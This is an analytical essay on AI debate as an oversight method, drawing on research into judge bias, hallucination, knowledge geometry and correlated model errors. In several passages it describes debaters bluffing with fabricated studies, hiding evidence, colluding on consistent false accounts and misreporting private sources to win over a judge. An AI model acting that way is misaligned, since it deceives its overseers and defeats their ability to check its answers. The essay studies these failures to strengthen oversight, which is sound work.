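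Sometimes the judge has the missing fact and only needs reminding, as with the passport problem in the vacation debate. A debater can even do this by accident. Suppose the doctor judging the drug debate once had a patient who fainted after taking the drug with grapefruit juice, and thought nothing of it. If Alice remarks that few researchers have studied fruit juices, the doctor may remember the patient. If J is what the judge knows, the limit on the verdict is I(Y; K, J), which can be well above I(Y; K). But debaters who don't know about the interaction have no reason to mention juice, and a chance remark could just as easily bring back a misleading memory.

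### Three readings of one coin

Debaters often have some relevant information but not enough to be sure. Suppose two debaters each have an independent reading of the hidden coin that is right 70% of the time. The judge is still right only 70% of the time, because the judge has to guess when the readings conflict. But when the readings agree, they are right 84.5% of the time.

With a third debater, the judge can follow the majority. If the readings are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

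If the three debaters are copies of one model and share a single reading, they always agree, and they are right only when that reading is right.

| | Three independent readings | Three copies of one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 78.4% | 70% |
| All three agree | 37% | 100% |
| Right when all three agree | 92.7% | 70% |
| Information about the coin | 0.31 bits | 0.12 bits |

A judge who mistakes the copies for independent witnesses will be far too confident. Three independent readings would all be right 34.3% of the time and all be wrong 2.7% of the time, so this judge puts the probability that the answer is right at 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or 92.7%. Over 1,000 coins, the judge reports 92.7% confidence every time and is right about 700 times.

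By one common measure, this judge would do better to ignore the debate. Forecasters often score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, where lower is better. The misled judge averages 0.26. Someone who heard nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25, and a judge who knew about the copying and said 70% would score 0.21. The judge's confidence keeps rising as copies are added, reaching 98.6% with five, but the answer is still right 70% of the time.

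Real models fall somewhere between full independence and perfect copying, and researchers can measure where. If the debaters know they are copies, one of them could tell the judge. But when both give the same answer, neither has an obvious reason to weaken it by disclosing this.

### What decides the verdict

If the transcript carries no information about the answer, an ideal judge ends the debate with the same belief as before. Suppose the judge is a doctor who knows that nine in ten combinations of a drug and a food are harmless. The best verdict is then always "harmless", which is right 90% of the time but wrong for every patient whom the combination would hurt.

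Real judges also respond to things unrelated to the truth. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied debates in which neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer to rely on. The questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models debated 145 of these questions in different pairings, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

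The judge tended to choose the same side of a question whoever argued for it. When the debaters wrote their turns simultaneously, an average of 84.5% of the judge's 24 verdicts on each question favoured the more common side. A judge who flipped a coin would average about 58%. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. The agreement could also arise because some positions are easier to defend, which they recognise as a risk.

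When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker in all but one of the pairings. Some debaters were more persuasive than others, and OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates. A skilled debater can therefore win often even when no debater has the relevant fact.

The same experiment suggests that debate may favor a false belief that both debaters share. Before the debates, the researchers asked each model for its own view several times, in different wordings. Models were more persuasive when they argued for the view they held. If both debaters wrongly believe that a drug is safe, the one assigned to argue that it is dangerous may be at a disadvantage because it has to argue against its own belief. The effect might not carry over from opinions to facts, but it gives no reason to expect the true side to win.

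The quality of the arguments may not help the judge either. A second model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments and tended to rate those that contradicted their writer's own view as clearer and more relevant.

Debate can overcome a judge's prior beliefs when the debaters know the subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and the human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Many judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. A debater who knew the facts could give them specific reasons to change their minds. Debaters who all lack the relevant fact have no such reasons to give and can fabricate them instead.

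Language models are good at producing plausible details. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper also shows that a model that has completed only its first stage of training should make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and that its error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appeared only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect an error rate of at least 20%.

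*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version of this work in *Nature*, uses the Good–Turing estimator in its proofs. The estimator uses the share of examples seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next example will be new. Two debaters trained on the same text may both invent answers where they lack the same facts.

Zero-sum scoring is meant to discourage false claims, because Bob gains by exposing Alice's errors. But he has to recognise an error before he can expose it. If Alice invents a study, Bob can say that he has never heard of it, but he would say the same about a real study missing from his training data. If he shares her false belief, he won't notice the error.

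Training may not correct this. Suppose Bob, while trying out different arguments, happens to claim that the drug is dangerous. He has no evidence, so the judge will probably side with Alice. Training then makes Bob less likely to repeat the true claim.

Giving debaters access to each other's activations, the internal signals a network produces as it works, would not help either. Irving and colleagues suggest doing this and say it would make intentional lies trivial to discover. But a sincere mistake would not show up as a lie, because the debater believes what it is saying.

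Winner-takes-all scoring can also encourage gambling. Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who starts a large fight because only a lucky result can save the game. In a debate, the equivalent could be a subtle argument that turns out to matter, or a lie. They suggest that the judge award graded scores, so that a debater is penalized for a risky move that worsens the average result. This works only if the judge can tell that a lie has made the debater's case worse.

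### Rewarding a debater who admits ignorance

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues propose that when debaters can't answer a question, the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that their ignorance is justified. If debaters didn't have to justify their ignorance, they could escape any question by saying that they don't know.

In the vacation debate, for example, Alice could claim that Alaska and Bali are too different for anyone to say confidently which is better. To defeat this claim, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that Alice can't counter with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds incomparable to it.

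A long board game is a more formal example. Suppose the debaters have 100 moves to establish who would win, and Alice says 100 moves aren't enough. They then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate can settle the question; otherwise, Alice has shown that the result depends on longer lines of play.

Irving and colleagues also illustrate the idea with two small game trees. Each path through a tree ends in a number, which one player, Max, wants to be high and the other, Min, wants to be low. The value of the tree is the number they reach if both play perfectly. The debaters argue about whether this value is at most 4. Max moves first. Some paths have three moves, but the debaters can play only two.

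In the first tree, Min can always answer Max's opening by steering to an end worth 4 or 2, so the value is at most 4. The longer paths don't affect this bound, so claiming not to know them doesn't refute it.

In the second tree, the value is 5, but establishing this takes three moves. Max first moves towards the long path. Min can avoid that path only by ending the game at 10, which is worse for Min. If Min follows the path, the two moves run out before Max can make the third. Max has then shown that two moves can't settle the question, so the plea of ignorance succeeds.

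In both illustrations, the debate is too short. The answer is already in the tree, and another move would reveal it. The same kind of plea suits an obfuscated argument. A missing fact is harder to handle because no sequence of moves would reveal it, but the plea can take a similar form. Alice says that nobody has tested the drug with this food, and Bob can defeat her by citing a test. If he can't, she has shown only that neither of them knows of one, which is still useful to the doctor.

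Irving and colleagues recognise that if the judge accepts pleas of ignorance too readily, the best strategy may be to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, which would make debate useless. Developers would notice this, because debaters would plead ignorance all the time. The opposite failure is harder to detect. A debater may answer when it should plead ignorance, and its opponent may be unable to win by pointing this out.

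### When a plea beats a bluff

Ordinary tests encourage bluffing. Kalai and colleagues compare two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the guesser scores higher. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that rewarding length and confidence over accuracy pushes a model towards detailed fabrications. *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on human feedback can make a model's language more overconfident.

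A penalty for wrong answers can make it better to decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability p should answer only if p − λ(1 − p) is above zero, so p must exceed λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%, so a model with a 70% chance of being right about the coin should decline to answer.

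Debate might do better than a test, because the opponent can gain by challenging a bluff. The following payoff model is an original illustration with made-up numbers, and it is not part of Irving and colleagues' proposal. Two equally persuasive debaters know that they lack the fact. Each can bluff or plead ignorance. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one bluffs and the other pleads, the one who pleads has a chance e of showing that the bluff has no support, and then wins. Otherwise, the judge sides with the plea with probability g. The plea therefore beats the bluff with probability

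a = e + (1 − e) × g

If a, the chance that a plea of ignorance beats a bluff, is above one half, pleading ignorance is better whatever the opponent does, and if it is below one half, bluffing is better. Suppose a debater can expose a bluff only 20% of the time, and the judge, impressed by confident detail, accepts a plea over an unexposed bluff only 20% of the time. Then a is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%, and both debaters should bluff. If they could expose bluffs 40% of the time, a would rise to 52% and both should plead ignorance.

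The judge must also avoid rewarding false pleas of ignorance when the debaters know the answer. Suppose a debater who gives the right answer can prove it to the judge with probability d. A false plea then wins with probability (1 − d) × g, where g is the rate at which the judge accepts unresolved pleas, and this must stay below one half. If e is 20% and d is 30%, the judge should accept between 37.5% and about 71% of unresolved pleas. Debaters who don't know the answer do better by bluffing if the rate is below that range, and debaters who know it do better by pleading ignorance if the rate is above it.

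A judge who sided with the plea of ignorance exactly half the time in unresolved cases would give debaters the right incentive in both situations, provided they could sometimes expose a bluff and sometimes prove a true answer. Few judges are likely to be that neutral between a confident answer and an admission of ignorance.

With the right incentives, the remedy can help when the debaters recognise their own ignorance. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that nobody has tested the drug with the food. If Bob claims that the combination is safe, Alice can ask him to name a trial. If he can't, she wins, and the doctor learns to be cautious or to look for better evidence. The transcript still contains no evidence about whether the combination is harmful, so the information ceiling holds, but the doctor can see how little the debaters know. In the coin example, telling the judge that all three debaters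 share one 70% reading would lower the judge's confidence from 92.7% to 70%.

### Why the remedy fails for a shared false belief

Now suppose Alice and Bob are both 95% sure the drug is safe, because many older sources report no food interactions. Neither thinks pleading ignorance is justified. Under the test-style scoring above, a model this confident would decline to answer only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 19 points. A penalty that large would also stop models from answering when their 95% confidence is justified.

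Even if a debater in the debate model pleaded ignorance about whether a drug is safe, it would probably lose. Its opponent would cite the older sources, and a judge who trusts them would accept the answer "safe" as proven. The first debater could not say what the sources had missed. Repeated training would then teach both debaters to answer "safe" with confidence, just as it should when a drug really is safe.

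Asking a model the same question several times can reveal a guess, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, but it won't reveal a settled false belief, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that methods that check for disagreement between a model's answers can miss consistent, systematic errors, and that a confident response can be wrong.

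This failure of balance is hard to detect. Developers can count how often debaters say they don't know, but they would need to know the missing facts to tell how often debaters should have said it.

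## How debate's value depends on differences in what the debaters know

The information ceiling depends on what the debaters know together, which can be more than either knows alone. Young quantifies the benefit of combining their knowledge by comparing debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model criticises its own answers against written principles and learns from the criticism. The main result is a formula in which debate's advantage depends on how the two debaters' knowledge differs. Debate between two copies of one model has no advantage, which is a limitation for debate research because it often uses copies.

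### Knowledge as a region of space

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which one can picture as arrows in a space with many dimensions. Young represents every possible answer y as an arrow h(y), and what a model knows as a subspace, which is a flat region through the origin such as a line or a plane. The model can give only answers whose arrows lie in its subspace.

Another arrow, w, has length 1 and points towards good answers. The score of an answer is its inner product with w:

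K(y) = ⟨w, h(y)⟩

If the answer's arrow also has length 1, the score is the cosine of the angle between it and w, so an answer pointing along w scores 1 and one at right angles to w scores 0. A model does best by choosing the arrow in its subspace whose direction is closest to w's. Its score is then the length of w's projection, or shadow, on the subspace.

Suppose a patient asks about a drug, and a complete answer covers dosage, side effects and food interactions. Each topic has its own axis, and w is (0.8, 0.1, 0.59), whose squares add up to about 1. Alice knows only about dosage, Bob knows only about side effects, and neither knows about food interactions. Alone, Alice can score 0.8 and Bob 0.1. Together they can reach any mixture of dosage and side effects, so their best score is √(0.8² + 0.1²), or about 0.806.

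Real models know many of the same things, and Young measures the overlap with principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in Alice's subspace and any direction in Bob's. The second is the smallest angle among the directions at right angles to that pair, and so on. For example, the two covers of a book opened to 30° share the spine, so the first principal angle is 0° and the second is 30°.

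Every angle above zero gives Bob a private direction. To find it, take his direction v, subtract the part that lies along Alice's matching direction u, and stretch what remains to length 1:

ṽ = (v − cos θ × u) / sin θ

The private information value, η, is the length of w's projection onto the subspace spanned by Bob's private directions. It measures only private knowledge that is relevant to the question. If Bob also knows a lot about an unrelated subject, such as Norwegian football, that changes the angles but not η.

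### The formula and the part no debate reaches

Let K be the score of the better model alone, and call that model Alice. Young first shows that Bob's private directions are at right angles to each other and to everything Alice knows. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the best score the two can reach together, √(K² + η²). Subtracting what Alice could score alone leaves the advantage of debate:

Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

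With K = 0.8, an η of 0.1 gives an advantage of about 0.006, as in the drug example. An η of 0.5 gives about 0.143, so five times the private knowledge yields 23 times the advantage. When η is small compared with K, the advantage is roughly η²/2K, and Young doubts that an advantage this small would justify using a second model. When η is much larger than K, the advantage is close to η, and a single model misses most of what is achievable.

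A shared knowledge gap is the part of w that lies outside both subspaces. Its length is

√(1 − K² − η²)

or about 0.59 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. In the drug example it is everything about food. No debate between these two models reaches it, however well they argue. With η at 0.1, the best possible debate scores 0.806 instead of 1, so the gap costs about 0.194, roughly 31 times what debate adds.

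Young's model understates the harm ignorance can do. In the model, a missing direction only lowers the score, because the debaters still give the best answer their knowledge allows, and that answer can't score below zero. The pharmacologists of 1988, by contrast, lacked a fact that made their otherwise sensible advice risky. The model also leaves out shared false beliefs. Its debaters optimise against a judge who scores every answer correctly, so they have no reason to settle on a confident mistake.

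### What the angles do and don't predict

Young also works out a special case in which all the principal angles equal θ and w lies equally close to every principal direction of both models. In that case η = K × tan(θ/2). Debate then raises the score by 0.4% when θ is 10°, 3.5% at 30°, 15% at 60° and 41% at 90°.

The paper says the advantage "grows without bound" as the angles approach 90°, but this conflicts with its own formula. The tangent of half of 90° is 1, so η can't exceed K in this special case. K² + η² also can't exceed 1, so the advantage never rises above 0.29.

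Outside the special case, a small angle doesn't guarantee a small advantage. Suppose Alice's knowledge is a single line, Bob's is another line 1° away, and w lies in the plane that contains both. Alice might score 0.80 alone and Bob 0.81. Any two different lines span the whole plane, so the formula gives them a joint score of 1. At 0° the gain disappears. To achieve the gain at 1°, the debaters would have to isolate the difference between their lines and magnify it 57 times, which would magnify any error in their knowledge by as much.

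This matters for one of Young's main conclusions, that debate loses its value as models trained on similar data grow more alike. The theorem supports that conclusion only if w is spread evenly over the directions, or if noise, which the model leaves out, swamps small differences. The conclusion is still plausible, and Young offers it as an explanation for evidence that oversight suffers when models make similar mistakes. Young reports no measurements of real models. The angles are easiest to define for models fine-tuned from the same base, because those models represent text in a common way. For unrelated models, a researcher would first have to translate one model's representation into the other's, and the angles would partly reflect the translation.

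### Who holds the useful knowledge

Young's classification of debates by shared, one-sided and compositional knowledge follows from the geometry. If the debaters' knowledge is shared, η and the advantage of debate are both zero.

When knowledge is one-sided, Δ can be zero, because it measures debate's gain over the better model alone. If Bob knows everything Alice knows and has also read the decisive study, he can give the best answer without her. Young describes one-sided knowledge as a case where one debater knows the better answer, and says the advantage is positive. In Young's example, though, each debater knows something the other lacks. Each scores 0.71 alone, and they score 1 together only because the best answer combines their private knowledge. Debate can still help a doctor who doesn't know which of two models has read the study, but Δ doesn't measure that benefit.

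Young thinks debate forces private knowledge into the open because a debater who withholds it will lose. Economists have studied a similar question and found less encouraging results. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) analyses interested parties who may each hold different evidence, which they can hide but can't falsify. Hiding can work because some parties have no evidence, and the decision maker can't tell them apart from those who are hiding it. If messages cost nothing, each party reveals exactly what it would have revealed without a rival. If revealing evidence is costly, a rival makes each party reveal less, and the decision maker can end up worse off with two opposed parties than with one. A rival improves disclosure only when hiding evidence is costly, for example because of fines.

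Unlike these parties, debaters can answer each other and care about winning. But a limit on the number of statements acts much like a cost of disclosure, because each fact a debater uses takes the place of another. The analysis also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise debaters if someone later finds that they withheld relevant evidence.

In compositional debates, the best answer needs something from both sides. For a clear example, Young temporarily replaces the linear score with the smaller of two numbers, one measuring Alice's contribution and the other Bob's. An answer from either debater alone scores zero, but if Alice proposes an answer and Bob adds his part, the score becomes positive.

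Dropping linearity makes a larger difference than this example suggests. With a linear score, each useful piece of knowledge helps by itself, so a debater can tell that it is worth mentioning. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, study two parties who see different facts about the same cases and exchange only their predictions. Under suitable conditions, the parties end up at least as accurate as the best linear formula using all the facts. The method relies on one party's facts beating a constant guess, at least slightly, whenever the combined facts do.

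The matching-coins question from the previous section provides no such starting point. Each party says 50%, so they agree immediately and stop without pooling what they saw. The enzyme example works the same way, because neither debater's fact is alarming by itself. Debaters can state facts as well as predictions, but they need some reason to think a fact matters before they bring it up.

### When competition stops debaters from combining knowledge

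Even debaters who recognise that their knowledge is complementary may prefer to compete. Young models this as a game in which Alice moves first and Bob sees her move. Each can contribute its private knowledge or argue strategically for its own position. The answer scores R if both contribute, P if both argue strategically, and S if only one contributes, with R > P > S. Both debaters receive that score, and a debater who argues strategically also receives a bonus λ.

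Take R = 0.9, P = 0.7 and S = 0.4.

- With a bonus of 0.1, Bob prefers to match a contribution, because 0.9 beats 0.4 + 0.1. Alice knows this, and 0.9 also beats the 0.7 + 0.1 she would get from strategic play. Both contribute.
- With a bonus of 0.3, Bob would still match a contribution, since 0.9 beats 0.4 + 0.3. But Alice can now get 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 by arguing strategically, so she does, and Bob follows. The answer scores only 0.7.
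- Above 0.5, Bob would argue strategically even if Alice contributed.

The threshold is therefore λ* = R − P, which is 0.2 here. Above it, the debaters lose the whole benefit of combining their knowledge, even in the middle case, where Bob was willing to cooperate.

Young's game favors cooperation more than the zero-sum debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, because its debaters share a reward for a good answer. If each debater's payoff is instead its own total minus its opponent's, the shared reward cancels out and only the bonuses remain. Any bonus above zero then makes both debaters argue strategically, so the threshold falls to zero.

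Irving and colleagues considered making the game less competitive by rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, but nobody has a definition of honesty that a judge could apply in advance. The debaters might also collude by giving false accounts that sound consistent, and debate catches such lies only if one side gains by exposing the other.

Some evidence suggests that less competition helps. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* replaces the contest with a procedure borrowed from human mediation, in which models find where they disagree, examine the evidence for each side, and either reach a consensus or identify the crux. Judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this procedure, compared with 49.2% for standard debate. The procedure changes both the instructions and the structure of the exchange, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of incentives or locate a threshold.

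### Adding more debaters

The formula extends to any number of debaters. The best joint score is √(K² + η₂² + η₃² + …), where each η counts only what the earlier debaters lacked. Suppose the first debater scores 0.5 alone and every newcomer has an η of 0.3. The second debater adds 0.083 to the score, the third 0.073 and the fourth 0.065. If a debater must add at least 0.07 to justify its expense, developers should stop at three. The squares also can't add up to more than 1, so after eight newcomers, too little of w remains for a ninth to have an η of 0.3.

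Young also states that gains never rise if the most informative debaters join first, but the proof covers only the case where every newcomer brings the same η. In general, a fact that seemed almost useless can become valuable when a later debater supplies a second fact that complements it.

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy in voting and group discussion soon levelled off as they added identical agents, and that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. In their theory, they count independent lines of evidence instead of agents. If each new line has a probability α of uncovering something the others missed, then n lines leave at most (1 − α)ⁿ of the original uncertainty. With α at 30%, five lines leave at most 17%.

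This formula assumes that every new line has the same chance of finding what is missing, so the uncertainty falls to zero if the debate continues long enough. But that chance is zero if no model has ever encountered the fact. Young's formula handles this case better because the joint score stays below 1 as long as part of w lies outside every debater's knowledge.

### Judges who cannot score the answers

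Young assumes the judge scores every answer perfectly. A developer with such a judge could train one model directly on its scores, and Δ measures how much a second model would add. But people study debate because they don't have such a judge. For two identical debaters, Δ = 0 means the pair can't reach a better answer than one of them could alone under perfect scoring. Their debate may still help a weaker judge recognise a good answer.

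*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments with five pairs of models. In each pair, one model played both debaters and a weaker model judged. The first debater solved a programming or logic problem, and the second said whether it agreed with the solution. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. Where debate helped, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

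Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general law. But in their experiment, the difference in ability that mattered was between the debaters and the judge, and Young's formula doesn't include that difference.

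*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* shows the same thing with human judges. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 made the human judges more accurate, even though η is zero for two copies by Young's reasoning. Weaker AI judges did not correct their beliefs in the same way. This fits an idea reported in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

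Young's result fits best when the judge has no disadvantage either. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a setting in which the debaters and judge are the same model with the same information. In that setting, debate did not work well as a way for a model to improve its own answers without further training.

### Debaters who don't play perfectly

The formula also assumes equilibrium play, in which both debaters use their best possible strategies. Young accepts that trained models may not find these strategies, and treats Δ as an upper limit on what debate achieves. Li and colleagues offer some help, because they expect training to be more stable in their protocol, where honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. But their result is about checking Alice's claims, and it doesn't give debaters a way to discover that their facts belong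 together.

A group of models can start with the correct answer more often and still choose it less often after discussion. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) reports an experiment in which copies of one model, Gemma-3-12B, worked on 262 hard mathematics problems. Giving the copies different instructions and different amounts of randomness made their first answers more varied, so the share of problems that at least one copy solved rose from 67.8% to 70.0%. But after discussion, the majority of the varied copies was right at most 63.7% of the time, compared with 67.9% for copies with uniform settings.

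Another experiment supports the emphasis on private knowledge but doesn't match Young's formula. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), models forecast events after reading different parts of a pool of evidence and discussing them. Letting every model read the whole pool hurt the forecasts more than any other change to the method. Private evidence helped, but the amount hardly mattered as long as each model had some. Young's formula predicts almost no benefit from a little private evidence. The formula also can't explain why reading more would hurt, since the group had the same evidence either way and the best achievable score should have been the same.

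### Should debaters share weights?

Irving and colleagues suggested that the debaters share weights so that each could refute the other's lies. Young objects that this removes debate's advantage and calls shared weights "the degenerate case".

Irving and colleagues want debate to catch a model that says something it could know to be false. A copy of that model is well suited to this because it has the same skills and has learned the same facts. Young wants debate to produce a better answer than one model could, but a copy has no extra facts to offer. Young goes too far in claiming that the theoretical results on debate matter in practice only when debaters' knowledge differs, since copies have demonstrably helped weaker judges.

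Private knowledge also creates the problem that Irving and colleagues hoped to avoid. Bob can misreport a study that only he has read about, and Alice won't know. Young's perfect judge would detect this immediately, but a real judge needs evidence that doesn't depend on Bob's word, such as a genuine quotation from the study. Differences in knowledge are therefore most useful and least dangerous when debaters can prove what they know, so that the judge doesn't have to trust them.

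The doubly-efficient protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't require the debaters to have equal computing power. But both debaters can query the same oracle, so neither has facts that the other can't obtain.

Young suggests fine-tuning copies of one base model on different specialist material, such as medical, legal and scientific texts. The resulting debaters could be about equally skilled at arguing while each knew things the other didn't. For the drug question, one might be trained on pharmacology and the other on nutrition. They would have a better chance than two identical copies of putting the two enzyme facts together. But if the danger appears only in a trial that neither set of texts includes, they would miss it, just as identical copies would.

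## How often models make the same mistake, and how it can be detected

In Young's theorem, the value of debate depends on how the debaters' knowledge differs, but Young measured no real models. Other researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) study what they call false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim. This case matters most for debate because neither side has a reason to object, and the judge may take the agreement as a sign that the claim is true.

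### A formula for false agreement

Suppose Alice accepts a fraction p₁ of the false claims she meets, and Bob accepts a fraction p₂. Let ρ be their error correlation, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they accept exactly the same false claims. The rate of false agreement is then

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is due to correlation. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two models.

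Suppose Alice and Bob each accept 30% of false claims, and ρ is 0.36. Their developer could lower ρ to 0.26 by replacing Bob with a less similar model, or could make both models more accurate.

| Error rate of each model | ρ | Overlap by chance | Overlap from correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.36 | 9.0% | 7.6% | 16.6% |
| 30% | 0.26 | 9.0% | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% |

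Accuracy helps more because it reduces both kinds of overlap, but it helps less with the errors that remain. Of the false claims Alice accepts, Bob also accepts 55% in the first row, 48% in the second and 49% in the third. Bob is therefore about equally likely to catch Alice's mistakes under either improvement.

Two models can't agree on a false claim more often than the more accurate one is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.5% of false claims, but if the weaker model also makes every error the better one makes, both are wrong about 5%. The rate at which two debaters are wrong together can therefore differ tenfold, as it does here, even when the accuracy of each is known.

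### How much models' errors overlap

It is more serious for two debaters to give the same wrong answer than different ones, because when they disagree, one can attack the other's answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistake. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong option.

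Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random picks. Some matching above chance is expected, because one wrong option often looks more plausible than the others. Even so, when one model is wrong, a second model often won't give a different answer for it to argue against.

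More accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. Raw agreement is a poor guide to similarity, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

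CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 49% of the time and would pick the same wrong option another 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 65% of the questions, CAPA is 0.15 / 0.5, or 0.3. The full version uses the probability each model gives each option, so a near tie doesn't count as a complete disagreement.

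Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. On two benchmarks, CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. It rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, perhaps because they learned from similar instruction data.

Despite this trend, better models may agree on fewer false claims overall. Suppose error rates fall from 30% to 10% while ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.6. False agreement drops from 15.3% to 6.4% because the models make fewer mistakes. But the share of Alice's errors that Bob also makes rises from 51% to 64%, so an opponent becomes less useful for finding the remaining errors.

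A model acting as judge may also share the debaters' errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate.

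The highest correlations come from forecasting, but they are partly due to how the study measured errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The study defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of the three pairs of models correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

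Each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, so two forecasters' errors on the same event share the outcome, which raises their correlation. If two uninformed forecasters independently give random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for events that happen half the time, their errors will correlate at 0.96. Spiro's figures are therefore not comparable with correlations based on whether answers are right or wrong.

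All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias. Across five topics, the size of this bias had a correlation of 0.87 with the size of the bias in human forecasts made before ChatGPT was released. Five topics are too few to establish the pattern, but if models do learn their biases from human writing, a human judge may start a debate with the same false belief as the debaters.

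### When a whole group is wrong

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how close a panel of real models comes to independence. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

The average error correlation between two judges was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

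k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation and reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes.

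Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and judges who disagree with the majority may share a reasonable interpretation. But when the same nine models chose the better of two responses, a task with clearer right answers, their votes were still worth only about two independent votes.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair. If all three are fully independent, they are all wrong one time in eight. But suppose instead that three quarters of the time exactly one model is wrong, with each model equally likely to be that one, and the rest of the time all three are wrong. Every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three are now wrong together one time in four, twice as often as before.

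Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics questions. Every model was wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models were only 2.1% to 2.3%. The exact rate is uncertain because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key could make every model look wrong.

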